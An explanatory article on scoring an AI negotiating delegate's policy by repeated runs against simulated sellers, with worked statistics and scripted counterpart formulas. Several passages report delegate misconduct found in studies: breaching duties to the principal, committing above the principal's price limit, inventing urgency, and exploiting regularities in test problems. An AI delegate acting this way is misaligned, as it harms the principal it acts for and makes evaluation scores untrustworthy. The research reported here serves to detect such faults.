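# Evaluating an AI negotiator's policy by replaying it against simulated counterparts

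## Why judge a negotiator's policy and not its deal

In evaluation by replay, an evaluator runs an AI system that bargains on someone's behalf through many negotiations against simulated opponents and estimates its average outcome. Judging the system by a deal it has already made takes less work but is unreliable, because the price depends on both parties' behaviour and one deal shows only how the system did against one opponent.

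People have begun to hand real bargaining to AI systems. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) lists refunds, bills, deposits and sales among the tasks, and describes the arrangement in terms from agency law, which covers people who act for others. The *principal* is the person or organisation the AI negotiates for. The *delegate* is the AI system itself (a lawyer would say "agent"), and the *counterpart* is the other party, whether a person, another AI or a program. Under agency law, a human delegate is judged by duties owed to the principal, such as loyalty and staying within the authority given, and closing a deal does not fulfil them. Liu tested 17 language models in delegated negotiations and found that 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty.

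### Buying a used machine

Suppose a workshop owner will pay at most $1,000 for a used machine. The owner is the principal, an AI system is the delegate, and the seller is the counterpart. The $1,000 is the owner's *reservation price*, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. The seller also has one, and neither side normally knows the other's. A party's *surplus* is how much better the agreed price is for it than its reservation price. If the delegate buys at $900, the owner's surplus is $100. The *bargaining zone* is the range of prices that both parties prefer to no deal. If the seller would accept as little as $800, the zone runs from $800 to $1,000.

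*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the buyer's reservation price as r_b, the seller's as r_s and the agreed price as p. The buyer's surplus is r_b − p and the seller's is p − r_s, and both are zero if the talks fail. When there is a deal, the two surpluses add up to r_b − r_s whatever the price, so haggling inside the zone only moves money from one side to the other. When r_s exceeds r_b, the zone is empty. A seller who needs $1,100 for the machine cannot make a deal worth having with this owner, so the delegate should walk away.

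Some delegates exceed their principal's limit, and a single deal is enough to reveal this fault. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose delegate committed to $900.

Skill is much harder to judge from one result. A firm delegate may fail to get a deal because the seller is patient, while a soft one may pay $850 and look skilled because the seller has to clear a garage by Friday. The owner cannot correct for this without knowing the seller's reservation price, which they never learn. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the other side can affect an outcome, using 1,049 games among fifteen language-model agents. In each game, one agent asked for money and another held $100, with instructions to keep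 as much as it could. Every agent met every other in both roles, which made it possible to separate the two sides' influence. The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred and the identity of the asker explained 2%, or 22% and 4% without the most extreme agents. Asking for money is not the same as buying a machine, so these percentages do not carry over to purchases. But anyone who had rated an asker by how much it got in one game would mostly have been rating the holder.

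### What the policy includes

Before the next purchase, the owner wants to know how the delegate tends to behave and what that behaviour earns across the sellers it might meet. This is a question about the delegate's *policy*, the rule that turns what it has seen so far into its next message, offer, acceptance or exit. Zhang and colleagues write a policy as π, which maps an information state to an action. The information state holds the offers and messages so far, private facts such as the reservation price, and the delegate's beliefs about the counterpart. A policy can be random, giving each possible action a probability, so the same state can lead to an offer of $850 on one run and $900 on the next.

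A hand-written program's policy is its code, and its makers can check that the code accounts for its moves. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a rule-based program in a bargaining competition and afterwards ran its logged decisions back through the code. Excluding one deliberately random component, the code reproduced 139,071 of 139,072 moves to the cent. A language-model delegate has no such set of written rules. Its policy depends on the model version, the instructions, the tools, the memory, the sampling settings and the software that connects them. Changing any of these creates a different policy, which has not yet been scored.

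Some changes to an AI negotiator affect its results much more than others. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through the same 1,800 simulated price negotiations with the same prompts. Where a deal was possible, GPT-5.5 captured 61% of the bargaining zone on average, up from 53% for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 captured less than its predecessor, 4.6 (66% against 69%). Further training can have a much larger effect. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals, the share of its money that it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. Instructions may have less effect than principals expect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial marketplace for employees' belongings, telling delegates to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, whereas changing the model raised the price of the same broken bike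 from $38 to $65.

A model's harness is the software around it, which assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. In negotiation, one such design choice is whether the delegate can consult its principal during the talks. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, held the game and the principal's preferences fixed over 11,200 runs. Some delegates had only a written description of those preferences, while others could question a simulated principal. Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when the principal was available. When the principal replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared, but delegates still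 engaged in the misconduct that came with a principal's presence, such as inventing urgency. A good score for a delegate working alone is therefore not enough to predict how the same model will act when it can consult its principal.

The evaluator also has to control the delegate's memory and other inputs. A delegate that carries notes from last week's purchase into this one starts from a different state, so the evaluator has to start every run with the same notes. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) trained a negotiator for a simulated freight market by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). They traced its poor payoffs to an unnoticed difference between its input values and those used in training.

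A model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it picks its words, but setting it to 0 does not make the results repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six configurations of coding agents. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and some of that variation remained at temperature 0. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also concludes that one run is not a reliable measure of a configuration. So even with the same seller, the owner of the machine would need more than one purchase to learn how well the delegate negotiates.

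### Three meanings of replay

No owner can send a delegate to buy the same machine five hundred times from real sellers. Replay instead repeats the negotiation against a *simulator*, a program or model that plays the counterpart. But people use "replay" for three procedures, which produce different kinds of evidence.

In a fresh negotiation, the delegate and a simulated seller start from the beginning and respond to each other. Zhang and colleagues used fresh negotiations and gave every model the same set-ups, with the same hidden limits and the same random draws on the simulator's side. The simulator then responded to each model's own offers.

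An evaluator can also restart a recorded negotiation from a chosen turn by restoring the history up to, say, the seller's third offer, handing it to the delegate and letting both sides continue live. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests agents that operate software tools in a similar way. It saves 129 points at which an agent had just made a mistake, restores the history and the state of the software at each, and has different models continue from there. Where the task involves a customer, a simulated one responds to the new continuation. Restarting gives every policy the same difficult moment, but the policy inherits moves it might never have made. For example, a firm delegate that takes over halfway through a soft delegate's negotiation has to continue from the concessions already made.

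Chance also affects what happens after a restart. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment on language models in a game of hidden roles, reran each saved point with nothing altered, because the model could answer the same prompt differently. Those control runs showed how much change to expect from chance alone.

Rescoring means computing something new from a finished transcript without rerunning the negotiation, such as the surplus, the size of each concession, or whether the delegate revealed the $1,000 limit. This takes little compute and is enough for questions about what happened, but it can't show how the seller would have answered a different offer. Statistical methods can learn somewhat more from old records. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) applies off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's average result without letting it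 talk to people, for instance from conversations that other policies produced. The estimate still needs records that contain moves similar to those the new policy would make.

Replaying the counterpart's old lines to a new delegate fails because each line responds to what the recorded delegate did, and stops making sense once the new one does something else. A seller's "I can't go as low as $700" is no reply to a delegate that opened at $850. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain this problem in *SWE-WhatIf*, using recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. One simulator they tested could choose when to send the recorded messages but had to keep their content and order. In 96% of its replays, it fell back at least once on passive replies, accepting whatever the agent had done or telling it to continue.

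Srivastava and Aqlan measured how much replaying recorded offers distorts results in bargaining. In live play, a version of their program that opened with an even split and settled for less in early rounds lost 188 rating points per game against the standard version, on a scale where 80 points make one percentile. When they replayed logged games with opponents that repeated their recorded offers, the loss was 356 to 379 points. The replays with these unresponsive opponents correctly showed a loss but roughly doubled its size.

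### From tournaments to language models

Repeated play against many opponents is older than language-model delegates. Researchers have entered programs in a yearly negotiation tournament since 2010. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) record in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that it began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 in total. A separate line of work trained neural networks to negotiate in ordinary sentences, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace it to a 2017 bargaining task named "Deal or No Deal". Benchmarks for large language models followed, many of which have one model bargain against another. Zhang and colleagues object that the opposing model is a black box with unstated preferences, so the result mixes the delegate's competence with the counterpart's variability. They responded with a simulator that has known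 limits and a known rule of behaviour. Liu adds a principal, who sets a limit and must approve some of the delegate's steps.

### Realism and exploitation

The workshop owner can learn from a replay score only to the extent that the simulated sellers resemble real ones. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* warns that errors in a learned simulator accumulate as a conversation proceeds, so long negotiations are especially vulnerable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing real users with simulated ones can change an agent's measured success rate. They also found that the usual checks on simulators miss some faults. They planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users of AI assistants and applied the evaluation methods of four earlier studies. The best of these caught six, and none detected a simulated user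 instructed to favour one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' ranks. A simulated seller that favours one delegate's writing style could pass the same checks.

The other doubt is that the delegate may score well by exploiting whatever it is tested on. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe MiCRO, a negotiating strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent but outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of the tournament by exploiting regularities in the test problems. Srivastava and Aqlan openly tailored their program to its opponents, setting its demands from the payoffs of past players. One of its tactics, a counteroffer at the opponent's limit just before the deadline, secured a deal in 216 of 246 attempts and took a median 99% of the bargaining zone. People often reject lopsided offers even when they lose by doing so, so the same tactic used on a human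 seller might leave the workshop without a machine.

A more realistic simulator would not remove this second worry. It could match people closely in ordinary bargaining and still have a weakness that ordinary bargaining never exposes, and a delegate tuned over thousands of runs against it would have many chances to find that weakness.

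## Calculating a policy's expected outcome

The arithmetic of a replay score is the same whether the simulated sellers are lifelike or crude. The evaluator wants to know the policy's *expected utility*, the average of all the results it could produce, in which more probable results count for more. In symbols:

V(π) = E[u(π, x, t, ε)]

Here π is the policy and x is the scenario, which includes the machine for sale, the owner's limit and the number of rounds. The counterpart's type, t, includes its hidden limit and how it bargains, and ε represents all the random draws during the talks. The function u assigns a number to one finished negotiation, in this case the buyer's surplus. E is the average over scenarios, types and draws.

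No one can list every conversation a language model might have with every seller, so the evaluator estimates the average from a random sample. This is the Monte Carlo method:

1. Draw a scenario from the kinds of purchase the delegate will face.
2. Draw a counterpart from the simulated population, in which each type has a set share.
3. Start the delegate from its standard state and let both sides negotiate until they reach a deal, one of them leaves or the rounds run out.
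4. Score the outcome, and record the scenario, the counterpart's type and the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator).
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are n scores.
6. Average the n scores.

The average tends towards V(π) as n grows.

### A firm policy and a soft one

Suppose the workshop owner has to choose between a firm delegate and a soft one. Of the sellers the delegate might meet, 60% are patient and 30% are urgent. The other 10% can't sell for less than $1,100, which is above the owner's $1,000 limit. The figures below are invented.

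| Seller | Share | Firm policy | Soft policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 60% | deal in 50% of runs, surplus $200 | deal in 95% of runs, surplus $160 |
| Urgent | 30% | deal in 90% of runs, surplus $400 | deal in 100% of runs, surplus $200 |
| Needs $1,100 | 10% | no deals | deal in 20% of runs, loss $100 |

The expected values are:

Firm: 0.6 × 0.5 × $200 + 0.3 × 0.9 × $400 = $60 + $108 = $168

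Soft: 0.6 × 0.95 × $160 + 0.3 × 1 × $200 − 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 = $91.20 + $60 − $2 = $149.20

The firm policy is worth $18.80 more per attempted purchase than the soft policy. It gains $48 with urgent sellers but loses about $31 of that with patient ones.

Because failed talks score zero, the average score equals the chance of a deal times the average surplus when there is one. For the firm policy that is 57% times $295, and for the soft policy 89% times $168. An owner who looked only at deal rates would choose the soft policy, and one who looked only at prices paid would overrate the firm one. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses the same split, known as a hurdle decomposition, for agents' scores on other tasks. In the price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 took 72% of the bargaining zone in the deals it closed and Claude Opus 4.6 took 70%. But GLM-5.1 closed 95% of the negotiations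 where a deal was possible, compared with 99% for Claude, and the overall difference between them was within sampling error.

The ranking of the two policies depends on $1,000 being the owner's true limit. Suppose the owner named $1,000 as a budget but would pay $1,060 rather than go without the machine. Each deal is then worth $60 more than its score, and the soft policy moves ahead because it closes more deals. The two policies are equal at a true limit of $1,058.75, so a small error in stating the limit can reverse the choice.

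Scenarios with no bargaining zone need their own score, because in them a deal is a failure. Purchases at $1,100 in these scenarios make up two percentage points of the soft policy's 89% deal rate. Each one breaks the owner's limit, yet together they lower the policy's average by only $2. Scoring the two kinds of scenario separately reveals this fault. Where a deal is possible, the firm policy closes 63% of the time and the soft one 97%. Where no deal should be made, the soft policy still closes 20% of the time, while the firm policy never does.

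Random sampling also produces few of these cases. In 50 runs, the delegate would meet about five sellers who need $1,100, and there is a 36% chance that the soft policy would sign no bad deals. An evaluator can run extra such scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues did with 600 of their 1,800 negotiations, and then weight them to match their real share when calculating the overall average.

### How many runs it takes

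Even a large sample can leave a comparison undecided. In a 2015 poker match, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, as Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT*.

The number of runs needed depends on the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. It equals the average of the squared outcomes minus the square of the average. For the firm policy:

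0.6 × 0.5 × 200² + 0.3 × 0.9 × 400² − 168² = 26,976

The soft policy's variance is 4,531, so its standard deviation is $67, compared with $164 for the firm policy. The firm policy varies more because it often gets $400 and often gets nothing.

The standard error of an average over n independent runs is the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by the square root of n. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average will contain the true value in about 95% of evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. After 100 runs, the firm policy's score has an interval of plus or minus $32, which is wider than the $18.80 the owner cares about.

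When the two policies run separately, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, 31,507. A 95% confidence interval around a difference of $18.80 excludes zero only if 1.96 × √(31,507/n) is less than 18.80, which requires at least 343 runs of each policy.

That number is a bare minimum. With 343 runs, the *estimated* difference will fall below $18.80 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Miller gives a formula for planning an evaluation that detects a true difference with a chosen probability. For a probability of 80%, the formula replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the requirement to 700 runs of each policy.

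### Paired seeds

Part of the noise in the comparison comes from one delegate happening to meet more urgent sellers than the other. An evaluator can remove this by using *paired seeds*, which means giving every policy the same scenarios, counterparts and random draws, and then averaging the differences within each pair. The variance of one such difference is:

Var(firm) + Var(soft) − 2 Cov(firm, soft)

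The covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With a patient seller, the policies earn $100 and $152 on average (counting failures as zero). With an urgent one they earn $360 and $200, and with one who needs $1,100 they earn $0 and −$20. If both face the same sequence of seller types, and chance is otherwise independent, the covariance is:

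0.6 × 100 × 152 + 0.3 × 360 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 × (−20) − 168 × 149.20 = 5,654

The variance of the difference falls from 31,507 to 20,199. With 220 pairs, the confidence interval around an $18.80 difference now excludes zero, and 449 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested the method on two tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households. With 44 runs, the paired analysis estimated the change in wealth inequality at between −0.052 and −0.027 on the Gini scale. Treating the same runs as independent gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes a possible increase. Results under the two policies were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.99. In the machine example the correlation is only about 0.5, so pairing helps less. Sharma also notes that pairing gains nothing when the correlation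 is zero and does harm when it is negative. The correlation could be negative for two delegates if one did well only with stubborn sellers and the other only with yielding ones.

Setting the same seed once at the start of two runs is usually not enough to keep their random numbers matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, a paper on disease models. A typical simulation takes all its random numbers from one stream, so once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number may serve a different purpose. In a negotiation, a low offer might trigger a random check on whether the seller walks out, while a higher offer skips the check. The number that sets the seller's next concession in one run may then decide something else in the other. Klein and colleagues give each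 kind of decision its own stream and reset the stream's position at each time step. A simulated seller would have separate streams for accepting, leaving and conceding, indexed by round. In some of the paper's disease models, this method cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

If the patient seller's acceptance in the machine example depended on one shared draw, so that every seller who closed with the firm delegate also closed with the soft one, the required number of pairs would fall only from 220 to 210. Most of the gain comes from sharing the seller types.

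In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) used this design for a broker that bargains with trucking firms. During each negotiation, the broker's target price jumped by 5–40% in a randomly chosen round. They generated the jumps in advance and applied the same ones to every strategy. When a language model played the broker, they also ran each case ten times, because sharing the jumps doesn't control for the model's own randomness.

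Evaluators can rarely test two policies against the same live opponent in the same state. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of the opponent's behaviour improves an agent's play. Over 334 live negotiation games, the estimated gain was 1.9 percentile points, with an interval that included zero. Their online platform could not bring back the same opponent in the same state for a second policy, so they made that comparison in an offline simulation, where every strategy faced the same random shocks.

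Pairing helps only with comparisons. For a single policy's score, the evaluator can subtract some of the luck, as Burch and colleagues do in poker, where a player's result depends partly on the cards. In the machine example, the evaluator first guesses the expected surplus against each type of seller, say $100, $300 and $0, which averages $150 over the population. A $400 surplus from an urgent seller then counts as $400 − ($300 − $150) = $250, because meeting that seller was worth an estimated $150 more than average. Failed talks with a patient seller count as $50. These corrections average to zero, so even poor guesses leave the expected score at $168, but the variance falls from 26,976 to 11,076. Burch and colleagues' full method also corrects for a player's random choices when their probabilities are known, and it cut the number of poker hands needed by more than a factor of ten. An evaluator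 knows these probabilities for a scripted seller, but seldom for a language-model delegate.

### More scenarios or more reruns

The total variation in a policy's outcomes is the sum of the variation between scenarios and the variation when the same scenario is repeated. For the firm policy, 16,656 of the 26,976 comes from which type of seller it meets, and 10,320 from whether it happens to close with that seller.

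If the evaluator draws n scenarios and runs each K times, the variance of the average is:

(between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance / K) / n

Rerunning the same scenarios reduces only the within-scenario part of the sampling error, while adding new scenarios also reduces the between-scenario part. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that an evaluator with a fixed number of runs should cover as many different scenarios as possible. With 400 runs of the firm policy, the standard error is $8.21 if each run uses a new seller and $13.87 if 100 sellers are used four times each.

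Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to recommend the opposite, which is to add reruns. He compared language models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that variation between reruns was usually larger than variation between questions, so averaging several answers per question made comparisons much more sensitive. The machine example has the same pattern, because pairing removes much of the variation between sellers, leaving 8,989 from that source and 11,210 from reruns. But Wang's benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, whereas a simulator can usually generate another seller with about as much computation as a rerun. Reruns become the better choice when scenarios are scarce, for example when the owner has only a dozen recorded negotiations.

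One run per scenario is therefore an efficient way to estimate the mean, but it doesn't show how consistent the delegate is. The firm policy's 50% closing rate with patient sellers could mean that it always succeeds with half of them and never with the rest, or that it has a 50% chance with each. Trying the same seller again would help only in the second case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that a coding agent solved 34% of its tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 53% of the tasks at least once but only 16% every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If each policy had the same closing rate with every patient seller, the firm policy would score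 0 with them and the soft policy 0.81.

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0, as Zhang and colleagues did in their price negotiations, where they ran each scenario once. If the AI negotiator will work at a higher temperature, this tests a different policy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one coding model with the same surrounding software solved 31% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can bias the average or turn variation between reruns into variation between questions, which rerunning the same questions can't average out.

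This could badly distort the scores in the machine example. Suppose that all the chance in the closing rates came from the delegates' own sampling, and that temperature 0 turned each rate into whichever outcome was more likely. The soft policy would always close with patient sellers and never sign a bad deal, so it would score $156 and the test would miss its worst fault. The firm policy has an even chance of closing with patient sellers, which could become either outcome, so it would score $240 or $120. A real conversation involves many small choices and would not round off so neatly, but a single deterministic run per scenario would not show whether a similar distortion had occurred.

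### Runs that are not independent

The standard error above assumes independent runs. Reruns of one scenario break this assumption, and so do scenarios that share a seller, product or wording. If the first negotiation over a rusty lathe goes badly, the next three probably will too, so four such runs contain less information than four unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is the *clustered* standard error. The evaluator puts related runs in one cluster and makes sure that the clusters themselves are independent. The formula then adds a term for runs that err in the same direction:

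SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different runs i and j in the same cluster

Here s_i is the score of run i and s̄ is the overall average. If the runs in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the runs in each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

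Suppose the evaluator of the firm policy draws 55 sellers and runs the policy against each one four times, for 220 runs. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of $11.07 because it treats all 220 runs as independent. The correct figure, which accounts for the similarity between runs against the same seller, is $18.70. In a paired comparison, the evaluator also accounts for this similarity when calculating the standard error of the differences between the two policies' outcomes.

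Grading can also make runs dependent on one another. Software can calculate the surplus from the agreed price, but some evaluators also ask a language model to judge qualities such as the delegate's honesty, and every grade then depends on that model and its prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignore this dependence were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around an average that still contained the judge's error. A shared simulator causes the same kind of problem. If all 220 runs use one simulated market, the interval reflects only random variation within that market, and extra runs won't show how far it differs from the real one.

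### The worst tenth

An average suits a principal who makes many purchases and can offset a bad one against the others. A workshop that buys one machine a year has less chance to do so and may care more about how bad a bad result would be. For such a buyer, the evaluator can report the mean alongside the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies this measure to repeated runs of one fixed policy. In the paper's tests, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

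The firm policy gets nothing in 43% of its runs, so its worst tenth averages $0. The soft policy loses $100 in 2% of runs and gets nothing in another 11%, so its worst tenth consists of all the losses and some of the zeros, and averages −$20. The tenth percentile, a more familiar measure, is $0 for both policies despite the soft policy's losses. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) makes the same objection to percentiles, which don't reflect how severe the results beyond them are.

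That paper applies the measure to paired differences, which instead shows how much the owner could regret choosing one delegate over the other. In the firm delegate's worst tenth of pairs, it earns $172 less than the soft one, mostly because it has lost a patient seller. In the soft delegate's worst tenth, it earns $200 less than the firm one, entirely with urgent sellers. Neither is therefore a safe replacement for the other, even though the firm policy has a higher mean and does better in the worst tenth of its own outcomes than the soft policy does in its own.

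Tail measures are also useful when some outcomes are unacceptable however good the average is. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Similarly, the evaluator should report the number of purchases above the owner's limit separately, no matter how often the owner buys.

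These measures need more runs than the mean does. The worst tenth of 220 runs is 22 runs, about four of which would be the soft policy's bad deals. The estimate would be about −$9 with two bad deals and about −$32 with seven, and either count could easily happen by chance.

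## Scripted counterparts whose hidden limits are known

The worked example assumed that the evaluator knew how often each kind of seller closes a deal. In practice, the evaluator gets these figures by running a simulator. The oldest kind of simulator is a short program with a private reservation price and a rule for conceding towards it. Because the evaluator sets both, they know after every negotiation how much more the delegate could have got.

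### Rules for conceding

*Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out rules that simulators still use. Its programs were meant to bargain on behalf of British Telecom's departments and suppliers, for instance over the price and deadline of a customer credit check.

The simplest rules depend only on time. A seller with reservation price min and highest asking price max asks, at time t:

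price(t) = min + (1 − α(t)) × (max − min)

α(t) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × (t / t_max)^(1/β)

Here α(t) is the share of the price range that the seller has conceded so far, α₀ is the share it concedes in its first offer, and t_max is its deadline. A buyer offers min + α(t) × (max − min), where max is now the reservation price. The number β sets the shape of the curve. These are the prices of a seller that starts from $1,200, has a limit of $800 and allows ten rounds (with α₀ = 0):

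| β | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,184 | $1,100 | $944 | $800 |
| 1 | $1,120 | $1,000 | $880 | $800 |
| 2 | $1,021 | $917 | $842 | $800 |

A seller with β below 1, called "Boulware", holds out until the deadline is close. A seller with β above 1 is called a "Conceder". Whatever its β, a seller accepts any offer at or above the price it is about to ask, so the seller with β = 1 would take $1,000 in round 5.

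All three sellers come down to $800 whatever the delegate does, so a delegate that knew this would simply wait. Behaviour-dependent rules make waiting less attractive. In relative tit-for-tat, the seller copies the delegate's last concession in percentage terms:

next price = own last price × (delegate's earlier offer / delegate's latest offer)

If the delegate raises its offer from $800 to $840, a seller that responds in proportion lowers its price from $1,200 to $1,143. In the absolute version, the seller matches the $40 and asks $1,160, plus or minus a small random amount that helps the two sides escape a deadlock. A third version averages the delegate's concessions over several rounds. All three keep the price within the seller's limits and concede almost nothing to a delegate that never changes its offer.

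Faratin and colleagues also describe rules that depend on resources, such as the number of other interested buyers, and let a program mix several rules with weights that change during the talks. They thought theory alone could not predict which rules would succeed, because too many variables interact. So they ran each rule in randomly generated negotiations against opponents using a range of other rules, which is already a form of replay.

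The freight study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how little these scripts have changed. One of its five simulated trucking firms concedes steadily, and another copies the broker's proportional concessions. A third, the "hardliner", follows the time formula with β = 1/3 and leaves if the broker has not covered 60% of the price range by round 8. A fourth, with β = 1/5, barely concedes until after round 7. The fifth opens at 95% of the range, makes one large cut and then concedes only 2% a round.

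### The simulated seller in TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used for their price negotiations, adds chance and language to such a script. A negotiation lasts up to ten rounds, and the delegate may be the buyer or the seller. The counterpart's hidden type consists of its reservation price, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The delegate sees only the counterpart's prices and messages.

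Suppose the delegate is buying the workshop's machine, and both sides know the price must be between $500 and $1,500. The seller has a limit of $800, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance. It opens at a random distance above its limit so that the delegate can't work out the limit from the opening price. With these settings, it would open between $919 and $1,276, plus or minus a little noise.

When the delegate makes an offer, the program first decides whether to accept. It never accepts an offer below its limit. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues give the probability as:

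P(accept) = σ(6m + urgency − 2(1 − √(k/K)) + ρ × speed + ξ × rigidity)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The margin m is the distance between the offer and the seller's limit, as a share of the public price range. Acceptance becomes more likely as the current round k approaches the last round K. Speed is how fast the delegate has recently conceded. Rigidity is 1 if the delegate's last concession was less than a tenth of the price range and 0 otherwise. The coefficients ρ and ξ vary with the seller's stance. A conciliatory seller is more likely to accept after the delegate holds firm, while an aggressive seller is less likely to accept after the delegate either concedes fast or holds firm.

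For the mildest kind of neutral seller, ξ is zero and ρ is too small to matter. In round 5, this seller has a 63% chance of accepting $900 and a 48% chance of accepting $800, which would leave it no surplus.

If the program does not accept, it may walk away, but only from round 5 onwards and only if the offer is below its limit:

P(walk away) = σ(−4.5 + 30s + 1.5w)

Here s is the shortfall as a share of the price range, and w rises from 0 in round 5 to 1 in round 10. A seller who needs $1,100 and is offered $1,000 has an 18% chance of leaving in round 5 and a 43% chance in round 9. An offer of $900 raises the chance in round 5 to 82%. Urgency and stance play no part, because Zhang and colleagues did not want them to dominate the seller's behaviour. As a result, a delegate can never drive a seller away with an offer above the seller's limit, even a stingy one.

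If it neither accepts nor leaves, the program makes a counter-offer by moving a fraction λ of the way from its last price to its limit:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise

λ = 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency − λ₂ × (delegate's recent concessions) + stance adjustment

The stance adjustment is +0.10 for a conciliatory seller, −0.10 for an aggressive one and zero for a neutral one. The simulated seller keeps λ between 0 and 1, never raises its price and never goes below its limit. If the delegate has not moved, the neutral seller has a λ of 0.26 and lowers its price from $1,200 to $1,096. If the delegate has been raising its offer by $50 a round, the neutral seller lowers its price only to $1,106. The most hostile seller in the benchmark would respond to the same raises by lowering its price only to $1,188. The simulated seller concedes less to a delegate that concedes more, which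 is the reverse of tit-for-tat.

The program first fixes its decision and price, then picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing). GPT-5.2 writes a message to fit, but can't change the price. Nguyen and colleagues divide the work in the same way on the delegate's side, where a formula sets the broker's prices and a language model only puts them into words. This makes each price easy to audit and prevents a trucking firm from talking the broker into a bad one.

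In TERMS-Bench, the separation also means that the delegate's arguments don't affect the price, because none of the formulas takes its words as an input. Pointing out rust on the machine, for example, would not change it. The benchmark tests how a delegate sets prices and reads its counterpart, but not whether it can persuade.

### Three regimes and six families

The negotiations come in three regimes. In *overlap*, a bargaining zone exists. In *urgency shift*, the limits stay the same but the counterpart needs a deal more urgently, which tests whether the delegate takes advantage. In *no-deal*, there is no bargaining zone.

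The counterparts come in six families, all of which use the formulas above with different coefficients:

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | What its language reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | its own type | its stance, fairly reliably |
| Taciturn | its own type | nothing |
| Expressive | the delegate's recent offers | its stance, fairly reliably |
| Strategic | the delegate's recent offers | nothing |
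| Stochastic | a mixture, with a lot of noise | its stance, unreliably |
| Adversarial | the delegate's recent offers, very strongly | constant pressure |

The three stances are equally common in the first five families, but 80% of counterparts in the Adversarial family are aggressive. The delegate isn't told which family its counterpart comes from.

Candid and Taciturn sellers set their prices by the same rules, so if a delegate does worse against one of them, the evaluator can look for the cause in the sellers' language. The effect of language would be harder to isolate if the seller were a language model, because changing the model's instructions might change its prices as well as its words.

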